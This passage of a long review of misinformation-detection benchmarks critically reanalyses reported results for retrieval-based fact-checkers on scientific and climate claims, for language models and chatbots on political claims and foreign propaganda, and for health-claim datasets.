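Using the topic to decide which posts a human should check first seems defensible, provided that the platform measures the base rates on its own incoming posts. Using it to remove or label a post is much harder to defend, because the topic doesn't show whether that particular claim is true. A platform can use the topic for one purpose and not the other by training on equal numbers of real and fake posts in each topic, then multiplying the detector's odds by the current base-rate odds only where it wants the topic to count. MDFEND and its successors mix the base rate with the other evidence inside the network, so nobody can remove or update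 the base rate without retraining.

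## Scientific and climate claims checked against retrieved evidence

Most of the Weibo detectors judge a post by its own words and images. A system that searches for evidence should depend less on the patterns in one dataset, because it can look up missing information. But it can also reach a wrong verdict if the search returns the wrong documents. Usmanova and colleagues measured this by running nine models on four datasets with different kinds of claims and evidence. In this section, a domain means one dataset and the documents a system searches.

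### Four datasets and two contest systems

| Dataset | Claims | Documents to search |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 5,783 claims from fact-checking sites | 32,818 web documents |
| SciFact | 1,409 biomedical claims written by experts | 5,183 abstracts |
| ClimateCheck | 958 climate claims in social-media style | 394,269 abstracts |
| Climate-FEVER | 1,535 climate claims from the internet | 5,240 Wikipedia passages |

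SciFact is the dataset furthest from everyday misinformation. Its annotators wrote claims by rewording sentences in which biomedical papers cite other papers (*MultiVerS*, 2021), so the claims and the abstracts used to check them come from the same technical literature. Wadden, Lin and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Fact or Fiction* (2020) and found that simple ways of adapting a model to the domain worked substantially better than training on Wikipedia or political news.

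Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and Bulian (2020) collected real claims about climate change for *CLIMATE-FEVER* and searched Wikipedia for evidence. Each claim has five evidence sentences and takes the majority label among them, according to *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021).

*The ClimateCheck Dataset* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) pools 1,325 claims from five older collections. Of these, 887 were formal statements that Google's Gemini model rewrote as tweets, and 741 of the 887 came from Climate-FEVER. Much of the dataset's social-media language is therefore synthetic. Each label applies to a claim paired with one abstract, so the same claim can be "supported" by one abstract and have "not enough information" from another. This can make it hard to score systems that find their own abstracts, because the pair behind a verdict may not have been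 labelled.

Usmanova and colleagues' simplest models take only the claim as input. They include logistic regression on TF-IDF word weights and two fine-tuned neural networks, DistilRoBERTa and Longformer. The researchers also tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, without training them on the task. Each classified the claims once without evidence and once with passages found by BM25, which ranks documents by shared keywords.

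The other two systems, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, were entries in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest. Ullrich and Drchal (2025) describe AIC CTU in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*. The system cuts documents into chunks and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It picks the 40 chunks closest to the claim and keeps 10 that differ from one another. A language model then reads these with their surrounding text, about 60,000 characters in all, and writes questions, answers and a verdict in one step.

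In *SANCTUARY* (Dharamvaram and Hakak, 2025), a small language model gives a provisional verdict from memory and invents questions and passages of the kind a fact-checker might find. The system searches for text similar to these, first by keyword and then by meaning, and a larger model reads the results and gives the final verdict.

### The best average and the scores behind it

These are macro-F1 scores in percent:

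| Model | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| Logistic regression, claim only | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Longformer, claim only | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama 70B, claim only | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 | 36.2 |
| Llama 70B with BM25 evidence | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
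| AIC CTU | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 |
| SANCTUARY | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 | 47.1 |

SANCTUARY has the best average, but it scores 70.0 on SciFact and slightly below random guessing on ClimateCheck. Its lead over logistic regression comes entirely from SciFact. On the other three datasets, SANCTUARY averages 39.5 and logistic regression, which is given no evidence, averages 44.5.

The figure of 31.5 is probably too low. In an appendix, Usmanova and colleagues list SANCTUARY's F1 for each ClimateCheck label as 0.71, 0.45 and 0.37, which average 0.51, or 51 on the same scale. The equivalent lists for SciFact and AVeriTeC match the main results. If 51 is right, SANCTUARY is well above guessing on ClimateCheck and its overall average is 52. It would still score below logistic regression on ClimateCheck, so the ranking there would not change.

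Usmanova and colleagues suggest that SANCTUARY does well on SciFact because it groups related sentences before searching, which suits a dataset whose labels depend on particular sentences in an abstract. They didn't test this by turning the grouping off. AIC CTU finds more of the relevant abstracts among SciFact's 5,183, with 73 percent in its top five results against SANCTUARY's 65 percent, but scores 22 points lower on the verdicts. Most of the difference between the two systems on SciFact must therefore arise after the search.

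### How the contest winner changes with the scoring

The contest ranks systems by the AVeriTeC score, the share of claims for which the verdict is right and the evidence is also good enough. Usmanova and colleagues call SANCTUARY the runner-up, but it came third. The official results, in Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, are 33.2 percent for AIC CTU, 27.1 for a system called HUMANE and 25.3 for SANCTUARY. Usmanova and colleagues' own runs put either system ahead, depending on the dataset and the measure:

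| Dataset | AVeriTeC score: AIC CTU | AVeriTeC score: SANCTUARY | Accuracy: AIC CTU | Accuracy: SANCTUARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 53.6 | 22.0 | 60.6 | 70.9 |
| SciFact | 39.0 | 49.0 | 56.6 | 70.2 |
| ClimateCheck | 0.0 | 46.0 | 39.7 | 37.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | 14.9 | 32.5 | 45.2 | 44.6 |

On the contest's dataset, AIC CTU's AVeriTeC score is 32 points higher than SANCTUARY's, but its accuracy is 10 points lower. On the two climate datasets, SANCTUARY has the higher AVeriTeC score and AIC CTU is slightly more accurate. SANCTUARY has the higher macro-F1 on all four datasets.

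SANCTUARY's AVeriTeC score on ClimateCheck (46.0) is higher than its accuracy (37.0). The score gives credit only for correct verdicts, so the two numbers can't both be right if they cover the same claims. This is another sign that the main results understate how well SANCTUARY did on ClimateCheck.

The AVeriTeC scores in this comparison deserve little weight because Usmanova and colleagues used an old version of the score that the organisers had already abandoned. That version compares the wording of the retrieved evidence with questions and answers written by annotators, which the other three datasets lack. Akhtar and colleagues report that it had almost no correlation with human ratings of the evidence. For 2025 they had a language model break the annotators' evidence into single facts and count how many the retrieved evidence covers. Evidence passes if it covers more than half of them.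 The new score's correlation with human ratings was about 0.41 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance, which is better but not high.

The change altered the ranking of the seven 2025 systems for which Ullrich and Drchal give both scores. Under the old version, the organisers' baseline came first with 0.50, AIC CTU fifth with 0.41 and SANCTUARY last with 0.16. Under the new one, AIC CTU came first with 0.33, SANCTUARY third with 0.25, and the baseline tied for last with 0.20.

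### When evidence helps and when it hurts

Usmanova and colleagues compared each Llama model with and without retrieved evidence to find out what the search step contributes. They also replaced the retrieved evidence with what they call gold evidence, the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. The first four rows give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
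|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: retrieved evidence instead of none | +21.6 | +0.3 | −24.4 | +3.9 |
| Llama 70B: retrieved evidence instead of none | +6.8 | +0.3 | −19.4 | +20.1 |
| Llama 8B: gold instead of retrieved evidence | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
| Llama 70B: gold instead of retrieved evidence | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |
| Relevant documents in BM25's top five | 12% | 21% | 6% | 10% |
| Word overlap of claim and gold evidence | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.047 | 0.122 |

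Word overlap here is the Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It depends on the lengths of the texts. If a claim has 15 different words and all of them occur in an abstract with 150 different words, the overlap is only 0.10. Climate-FEVER's overlap is therefore high partly because its evidence passages are short. SciFact and ClimateCheck both use abstracts of roughly 200 to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), so comparing them is fairer, and ClimateCheck's overlap is about half of SciFact's.

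Usmanova and colleagues give a paraphrased example of how low word overlap can lead to a wrong label. The post "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis" shares no words with the relevant abstract, so the search returns a paper about sea-surface temperature instead. Given that paper, the model answers "not enough information", when the correct label is "supports". A model without evidence could have answered from what it had already learned about ice caps.

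They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. This seems right for SciFact and Climate-FEVER, where better evidence adds 18 to 22 points. The AVeriTeC result is odder, because the evidence helps even though BM25 finds only 12 percent of the relevant documents. This may be because several web pages can settle the same claim, but the annotators recorded only the ones they used. The contest's collection is also unusually easy to search because, as Akhtar and colleagues explain, the organisers gathered its documents with queries based partly on the annotators' questions and answers. In a check on 20 claims, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6, while the organisers' full set of queries found it for 19.

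The argument that poor search explains why evidence hurts is weakest on ClimateCheck. Llama 8B was 52.6 percent accurate there without evidence and 28.2 percent accurate with evidence retrieved by BM25. Adding the 14 points gained from gold evidence brings it to about 42 percent, still well below its score without evidence. The same sum for Llama 70B gives about 50 percent, compared with 53.9 percent without evidence. These estimates are rough because the gold comparison started from TF-IDF search instead of BM25, but poor search can't be the only reason that evidence lowers accuracy.

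The Llama accuracies with and without evidence may come from different sets of claims. Those without evidence, 52.56 and 53.88 percent, match 318 and 326 right answers out of 605. Those with evidence, 28.17 and 34.51 percent, match no whole number of right answers out of 605, but they do match 40 and 49 out of 142. Usmanova and colleagues say that they ignored unlabelled passages, which could have shrunk the test set. The drop of 24.4 points could then be partly due to a difference in the claims tested.

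### Claim-only scores that look too good

Logistic regression on the claim alone beats random guessing by 26.7 points of macro-F1 on ClimateCheck, compared with 13.7 on AVeriTeC, 6.5 on SciFact and 15.0 on Climate-FEVER. Usmanova and colleagues read this as a sign that the wording of ClimateCheck's claims reveals the labels. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025) make a similar point about climate research more widely in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, where they retested 29 datasets and found that many tasks rely heavily on surface keywords.

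Repeated claims could be a simpler explanation. Usmanova and colleagues list 3,199 claims for ClimateCheck, but *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports only 958 different claims in the newest version of the dataset. The larger figure equals that version's 3,023 training pairs of claim and abstract plus its 176 test claims. The training pairs come from about 780 claims, or roughly four pairs each, and Usmanova and colleagues' 605 test items are a fifth of those pairs. If they divided the pairs at random, nearly every claim in their test set also appeared in training with a different abstract, and a classifier could memorize its label.

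The Climate-FEVER scores fit this explanation. Most of them match a test set of 154 claims, a tenth of the dataset's 1,535 different claims, so few if any claims would appear in both training and testing. Logistic regression is only 39.6 percent accurate on Climate-FEVER. But Usmanova and colleagues say they removed duplicate claims, and they don't describe how they divided the pairs. Retraining the claim-only models with each claim kept in either training or testing, but not both, would settle the matter with little computing.

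Repetition can't fully explain the claim-only scores, because Llama 70B had no training on the dataset and still got 53.9 percent without evidence, compared with about 46 percent for always answering "supports". But a language model can score well on claims alone without relying on a shortcut. A model that knows the Arctic is warming can judge a claim about it without reading an abstract, and a claim-only test can't separate that knowledge from a lucky correlation in the wording.

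Noisy labels add to the uncertainty. Annotators of ClimateCheck's training pairs had good agreement (a kappa of 0.73), but Usmanova and colleagues cite a kappa of only 0.334 for the evidence labels in Climate-FEVER. They also examined 40 errors from across the four datasets, and both annotators attributed 38 percent of them to mistaken or debatable labels. However, these annotators were two Claude models, and they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.55).

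### A frontier model and a search agent

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a stronger model might cope better with bad evidence. Usmanova and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck. They also built an agent that could either give a verdict after reading the first results or ask for one more search, which returned eight passages instead of three. These are the accuracies in percent:

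| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| One search | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Agent with an optional second search | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Gold evidence | 87.3 | 70.9 |

One search more than halved the model's accuracy on AVeriTeC, from 81 percent with no evidence, although retrieved evidence had helped both Llama models on the same dataset. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the 49-point gap between one search and gold evidence to the quality of the evidence, since nothing else changed. That is a fair explanation of the gap, but it is more surprising that three poor passages led the model to wrong verdicts on claims it had judged correctly without them.

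Claude's instructions may explain this result. The published prompts for the Llama models tell them to answer "not enough" when the evidence is insufficient to decide. If Claude received similar instructions, it was following them when it gave that answer to three irrelevant passages, but the test marked it wrong. The paper doesn't include a breakdown of Claude's answers by label, which would show whether this happened. The 81 percent result is also weak evidence of performance on new claims, because the model may have seen AVeriTeC's published fact-checks in training.

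The agent's results are too limited to show that retrieval holds back even agents. The agent could search a fixed collection at most one extra time, and did so for 16 AVeriTeC claims and 17 ClimateCheck claims. It got 33 AVeriTeC claims wrong, so it made at least 17 of those errors without asking to search again. Deciding when to search again seems to be as much of a problem as the search itself. On ClimateCheck, the agent got two fewer claims right than a single search did, and using gold evidence got one more claim right than using no evidence.

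### Systems built for one domain

Specialised systems search ClimateCheck much better than general ones. In the 2026 ClimateCheck contest, the best system, ClimateSense, found 44 percent of the relevant abstracts in its top five results. SANCTUARY found 12 percent in Usmanova and colleagues' test, though the two test sets differ. ClimateSense combines keyword search with five ranking models trained on ClimateCheck, then uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, without further training, to judge claims against the abstracts. Its verdicts had an F1 of 0.740, weighted by how common each label is. The 2025 winner scored 0.725 on the same test set, with slightly better retrieval, so there was little progress in a year despite a much larger training set.

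Even these retrieval figures are uncertain, because nobody can label all 394,269 abstracts for every claim. In Abu Ahmad and colleagues' 2026 contest, one team came last on the official retrieval measure, with 9 percent of the relevant abstracts in its top five. More than four in five of the abstracts it returned had no label, so they counted as misses. When the organisers scored the unlabelled abstracts automatically, this team came first.

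The weighted F1 of 0.740 also combines uneven results within a single subject. "Refutes" was the hardest label for the systems, and one system marked 39 percent of the refuting abstracts as supporting the claim. The organisers compared two systems across five types of climate disinformation. Both were best at refuting claims that the effects of climate change aren't bad, and worst on claims that climate solutions won't work and on claims that climate science or the climate movement is unreliable.

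Retrieval was about equally good for every type of claim, so it doesn't explain the pattern here. Claims about solutions are often economic or a matter of values, and a paper's abstract can't settle them. Citing a scientific paper against the claim that science is unreliable assumes that science is reliable. The pattern makes sense, but the test set has only about 170 claims, and if it resembles the whole dataset, only about 50 of them contain any disinformation.

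AVeriTeC has a similar split by type of claim. In the 2025 contest, the seven teams had an average AVeriTeC score of 0.16 on claims about numbers, 0.25 on quotations, 0.30 on events and 0.36 on statements of somebody's position. Numerical claims made up 39 percent of the test set, so they pulled down every team's overall score. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a winning score of 63 percent in 2024. The winning score fell to 33 percent in 2025, but this doesn't mean that systems got worse, because the organisers had changed the scoring, collected newer claims and limited teams to openly available models that run on one graphics card.

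### Recommendations for testing

Usmanova and colleagues end with five recommendations:

- Always include logistic regression on word statistics, and distrust a system that doesn't beat it by more than 5 points of accuracy.
- Test on several domains, at least one of them outside the system's training data.
- Score retrieval and verdicts separately, and run the verdict step on gold evidence.
- Report F1 for every label.
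- Estimate how many of the labels are wrong.

The fourth has already been useful, because the per-label scores revealed the problem with SANCTUARY's result on ClimateCheck and showed that AIC CTU never correctly identified a claim with conflicting evidence on AVeriTeC.

The 5-point margin is less convincing because it comes mainly from the small sample of errors that the two Claude models labelled, and because one margin can't suit every test set. With 154 claims, sampling error alone is about 4 points on each score, so a 5-point lead on Climate-FEVER could easily be luck.

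Following the five recommendations would not have revealed the likely problem with ClimateCheck's claim-only scores either. That would require a sixth recommendation, to count the distinct claims in a dataset before splitting it and to keep all pairs that share a claim on the same side of the split.

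## Political claims given to language models and chatbots

PolitiFact published about 25,000 rulings between 2007 and October 2024, and researchers often test language models on them because every claim comes with a verdict. The rulings are free to read online, so they may be in a model's training data or appear in its web search results. A high score can therefore reflect either good judgment of the claims or access to the verdicts. In this section, a domain is a category of political material, such as claims from one kind of speaker, claims about one country or questions in one language.

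In a 2023 experiment by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo, ChatGPT matched PolitiFact's two-label verdicts on nearly 70 percent of claims. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, report that accuracy in that experiment ranged from 64.0 percent on campaign statements to 77.7 percent on blogs. Fact-checkers probably pick blog posts mainly because they look wrong, and a model that leans towards "false" does well on claims that are nearly all false, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT knew more about what blogs discuss. The 13.7-point gap is hard to interpret without the share of false claims from each kind of source.

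The overall figure has the same problem. In the sample that DeVerna and colleagues used two years later, 60 percent of the claims had one of PolitiFact's three false ratings and another 15 percent were half true. A detector that always answered "false" would have been right 60 to 75 percent of the time, depending on whether half-true claims count as false. The claims in the 2023 experiment may have been more balanced.

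### Fifteen models and six ratings

DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models the harder task of choosing among all six PolitiFact ratings. They tested the models on 6,137 claims, sampled evenly from every year of the archive, first without and then with summaries of PolitiFact's fact-checks. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries, and the system gave the model the three, six or nine closest in meaning to the claim. The number of summaries made little difference. Some of the models could also search the web.

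| Model | Accuracy, no summaries | Macro-F1, no summaries | Macro-F1, six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 29% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 0.23 | 0.89 |
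| GPT-4o mini with web search | 61% | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 77% | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Always answering "false" would have been right on 31 percent of these claims, with a macro-F1 of 0.08. No model without reasoning or search was clearly more accurate than that, partly because every abstention counts as wrong. Reasoning raised macro-F1 by only 0.06 on average where it helped, and lowered it by 0.03 for one Gemini model. Search helped the two GPT models a great deal but did not help Gemini, which included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers.

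The models scored very well with summaries, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six for 98 percent of claims. A model could get nearly full marks by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion but can't support the second, because a model given the verdict doesn't need to reason. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have made a better test.

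GPT-4o with web search also had access to the answers. In 46 percent of its responses, it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Even if all of those responses were right, it must have been right on at least 57 percent of the other claims to reach 77 percent overall. That is about twice GPT-4o's accuracy without search. It may have read some of the articles without linking to them, so its accuracy on claims that nobody has checked could be much lower.

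The paper gives scores by verdict for its best and worst results:

| PolitiFact rating | Claims | F1, GPT-4o with web search and six summaries | F1, Llama 3.2 3B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 639 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Mostly true | 910 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Half true | 907 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Mostly false | 929 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| False | 1,931 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Pants on fire | 821 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

Llama answered "mostly false" to about 70 percent of the claims. GPT-4o did poorly only on claims rated "pants on fire", and the counts suggest that it called most of the ones it missed "false", which is a minor error. Retrieval was also less reliable for "pants on fire" claims. Many of them may describe a viral image or video, like the claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic", which gives a text search less to match.

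DeVerna and colleagues collected 4,941 topic tags and the names of 4,759 speakers and other sources, but they don't report accuracy by subject or by party. GPT-4o with web search could therefore have done poorly on, say, state budgets or one party's politicians despite its overall score of 0.76. The researchers found that the sources the GPT models cited were mostly reliable and leaned left, but this doesn't show whether the models judged either party's claims less accurately.

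### Why some political claims are harder

PolitiFact's middle ratings require a judgement about how much an omission matters. A half-true statement "leaves out important details", while a mostly false one ignores "critical facts". A model cannot look up whether a detail is important or critical. PolitiFact rated mostly false Mike Pence's claim that American abortion law is closer to China's and North Korea's than to Western Europe's, but the claim's accuracy depends on which features of the laws one compares. By contrast, knowing who grows the potatoes is enough to settle the claim that all McDonald's fries come from Bill Gates's farmland.

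This is partly why the six-way task is so much harder than the two-way one. Because GPT-4o could read the rating, its score of 0.97 on half-true claims does not show that search and summaries solved the problem.

Some claims also lack the context needed to judge them. DeVerna and colleagues gave the models the speaker but not the date. A claim that unemployment is at a record low can be true in one year and false in another, and the claims they tested span 18 years. The missing dates probably lowered the scores of models without search, though the researchers didn't measure by how much.

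Made-up quotations are also hard to judge because the evidence against them is usually the lack of any record. When PolitiFact tested ChatGPT on two invented quotations in 2023, the chatbot found no record of either. It rated the one attributed to Kamala Harris "categorically" false but refused to rate the one attributed to the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene.

Recent events are even harder for a model that relies on what it learned in training. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) warned that accuracy on past claims may not carry over to new ones. DeVerna and colleagues found that scores were largely stable across the years, but the claims they tested stop in October 2024 and do not include breaking news. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, describes a study which found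 that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the war while it was under way.

Search helps a chatbot assess a political claim only if someone has already published a good answer. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. A claim in a presidential debate attracts several fact-checks within hours, while a false claim about a county election may attract none. A benchmark of political claims built from published fact-checks includes only the first kind.

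### Foreign propaganda in six chatbots

Tests of live chatbots avoid some of these problems because they use new claims and the products people actually use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each. In mid-July 2026, they put all 30 questions, in English, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

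An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

Meta AI failed on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

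NPR also found that chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most. Bing's rate comes from fewer than 15 answers because it showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions.

NPR's written findings don't compare the three countries, so the three-quarters average could combine good results on Russian narratives with poor ones on Iranian narratives. The test is also too small to compare the countries reliably. If the narratives were split evenly, each country would have five, and one narrative that every chatbot failed on would change that country's rate by 20 points.

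Another limit is that all 15 narratives were false. A chatbot that rejected everything would have had a perfect score, so the test can't show whether a chatbot also rejects true reports.

### Results by language and by a chatbot's country of origin

NewsGuard's own audits publish breakdowns. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western chatbots. The Chinese chatbots failed mainly because they often declined to answer questions on topics that Beijing considers sensitive. The audit counts declining as a failure, so the 53 percent overstates how often these chatbots spread the claims.

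The language of the question also matters. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. In a NewsGuard test, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. It repeated the claim that more than a third of the population had signed, citing the Russian state outlet Sputnik. When NPR's researchers asked a similar question in English, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Because these are different chatbots, the two answers illustrate the problem but don't show how much the language of the question affected them.

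Chatbots sometimes repeat false claims more often in English than in another language. Euronews (2025) describes a test by the newspaper *Les Echos* in which the French company Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58 percent of the time in English but 31 percent in French. The quality of a chatbot's answers may depend on what has been published in the language of the question, which would fit both this result and the one for Mandarin. French newspapers have presumably debunked rumours about the Macrons more thoroughly than English-language ones, while the Chinese government controls much of what appears in Mandarin.

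### British questions, asked every day

In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published an analysis of chatbots' answers about false claims and fake content circulating online. Several models gave its staff misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and quarrels in the royal family, both before and after the charity had written about the claims. Without the number of questions asked on each subject, examples like these can't show whether chatbots do worse on wars than on the royal family.

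For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

The results were mixed, and the summary of findings gives no overall rate. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The errors were in details. Several models presented old figures or policies as current, or gave a rule that applies in one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all four.

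A question about "the UK" would usually go into a single regional category, but the errors depended on differences between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Even a benchmark with a score for each country could miss this. Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,500 answers per chatbot, which shows how consistent the answers are but doesn't add subjects.

### What happens when users ask Grok

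Researchers chose the questions in all of these tests. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, instead studied 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the AI tools Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Most of the requests were about politics, economics and current events.

In a test of accuracy on 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. That last figure is a more useful benchmark than 100 percent, because it makes little sense to expect a bot to agree with fact-checkers far more often than they agree with each other. Grok fell about 10 points short of it and Perplexity about 6.

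A sample of 100 posts is too small to divide by subject. If 20 of them concerned economics, the sampling error for those posts would be about 11 points, larger than the gap between the bots and the humans. The study therefore provides very large-scale evidence of what people ask about, but does not show which of those subjects Grok handles badly.

Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, as do professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters. This could reflect real differences in accuracy, a shared bias, or both. Comparing the bots' ratings with fact-checkers' ratings separately for each party's posts would show whether they disagree more about one party, but it would not detect a bias they share.

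Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. DeVerna and colleagues also tested models through APIs, so their results may be a poor guide to the products the public uses, even when the underlying model is the same.

### Whether the weak spots have gone

Chatbots seem to debunk more falsehoods than they did a year or two ago. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's audits of ten leading chatbots, the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31 percent to zero. If every other answer was a debunk, debunks rose from 51 to 65 percent. Both shares could rise because the chatbots had stopped refusing to answer. NPR's figure of about three-quarters for 2026 would continue the rise in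 debunks, but NPR tested fewer chatbots, on different narratives and with its own scoring rules.

Average accuracy could rise without improving in the weakest subjects. The most detailed breakdown by subject comes from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026. The company asked four chatbots 3,136 questions about news and public affairs and graded the answers using AI judges it had calibrated against a panel of experts. About 30 percent of the answers contained at least one factual error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the figure for election questions as nearly 36 percent. On foreign policy, 35 percent of answers cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, compared with 15 percent overall.

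Forum AI also calls finance a particular weak spot, but its figures don't clearly support this. Claude's error rate was 43 percent on finance and 41 percent overall, while Grok's was 37 percent on finance and 43 percent overall. The label would be justified only if ChatGPT and Gemini did much worse on finance than they usually do.

The differences between chatbots were much larger than those between subjects. ChatGPT made errors in 9 percent of its answers, Gemini in 25, Claude in 41 and Grok in 43. The AI judges agreed with the expert consensus 86 percent of the time, so their mistakes could easily explain a gap of a few points between subjects. Those mistakes are much less likely to explain the gap between ChatGPT and Grok, unless the judges systematically misjudged one chatbot's style.

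In the 2026 tests, language models still had trouble with pro-China falsehoods, election details and rules that differ within one country, and the AI summaries in some search engines did worse than chatbots. For a reader checking a political claim, though, the choice of product probably matters more than the subject of the claim.

After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said that it had updated some of its answers. Repeating the same 30 questions next year would therefore show an improvement even if nothing else had changed. Testing whether a weakness remains would require new narratives from the same countries.

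## Health claims and health questions

As with PolitiFact's half-true statements, the verdict on a health claim can depend on how much a missing detail matters. Often, researchers have also studied the question and still don't know the answer. Medical experts checked the 750 everyday health questions in HealthFC against clinical trials and systematic reviews, and for 423 of them the verdict was "not enough information". In this section, a domain is either health as a whole, compared with general claims, or one subject within health, such as vaccines or nutrition.

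### Why health claims are hard to label

HealthFC's experts graded the strength of the evidence behind each supported or refuted claim as low, medium or high, but tests of detectors usually score only the verdict. One HealthFC question is whether masks reduce coronavirus infections when a large part of the population wears them. According to the explanation reprinted in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), masks can slow the spread, but nobody can state precisely how large the effect is. The explanation also notes that the data became fairly meaningful only after three years of the pandemic. "Not enough information" could therefore have been the right label in 2020 and the wrong one later.

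Many health claims don't specify the dose or the people they apply to. HealthFC labels "Do health benefits increase with duration and intensity of exercise?" as "supported" (*Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG*, 2026), but the label doesn't specify how much exercise, or for whom. Doctors deal with this by splitting a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) includes prompts that make a language model do the same before it gives a verdict.

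The evidence may also be narrower than the claim. A trial that tested a drug only in older women doesn't settle a claim about everybody. The annotators in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024) labelled such claims "partially supported" or "partially refuted". They used "unverifiable" if three minutes of searching a database of biomedical papers found nothing, so that label partly reflects how easy the evidence was to find.

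A true fact can also mislead. In the invented flu vaccine example, the ministry did withdraw one batch. A post that reported the withdrawal without mentioning the wrong expiry date would contain no false statement, but many readers would conclude that the vaccine was dangerous. A detector that checks each statement against evidence would not flag it.

### Fifty questions for five chatbots

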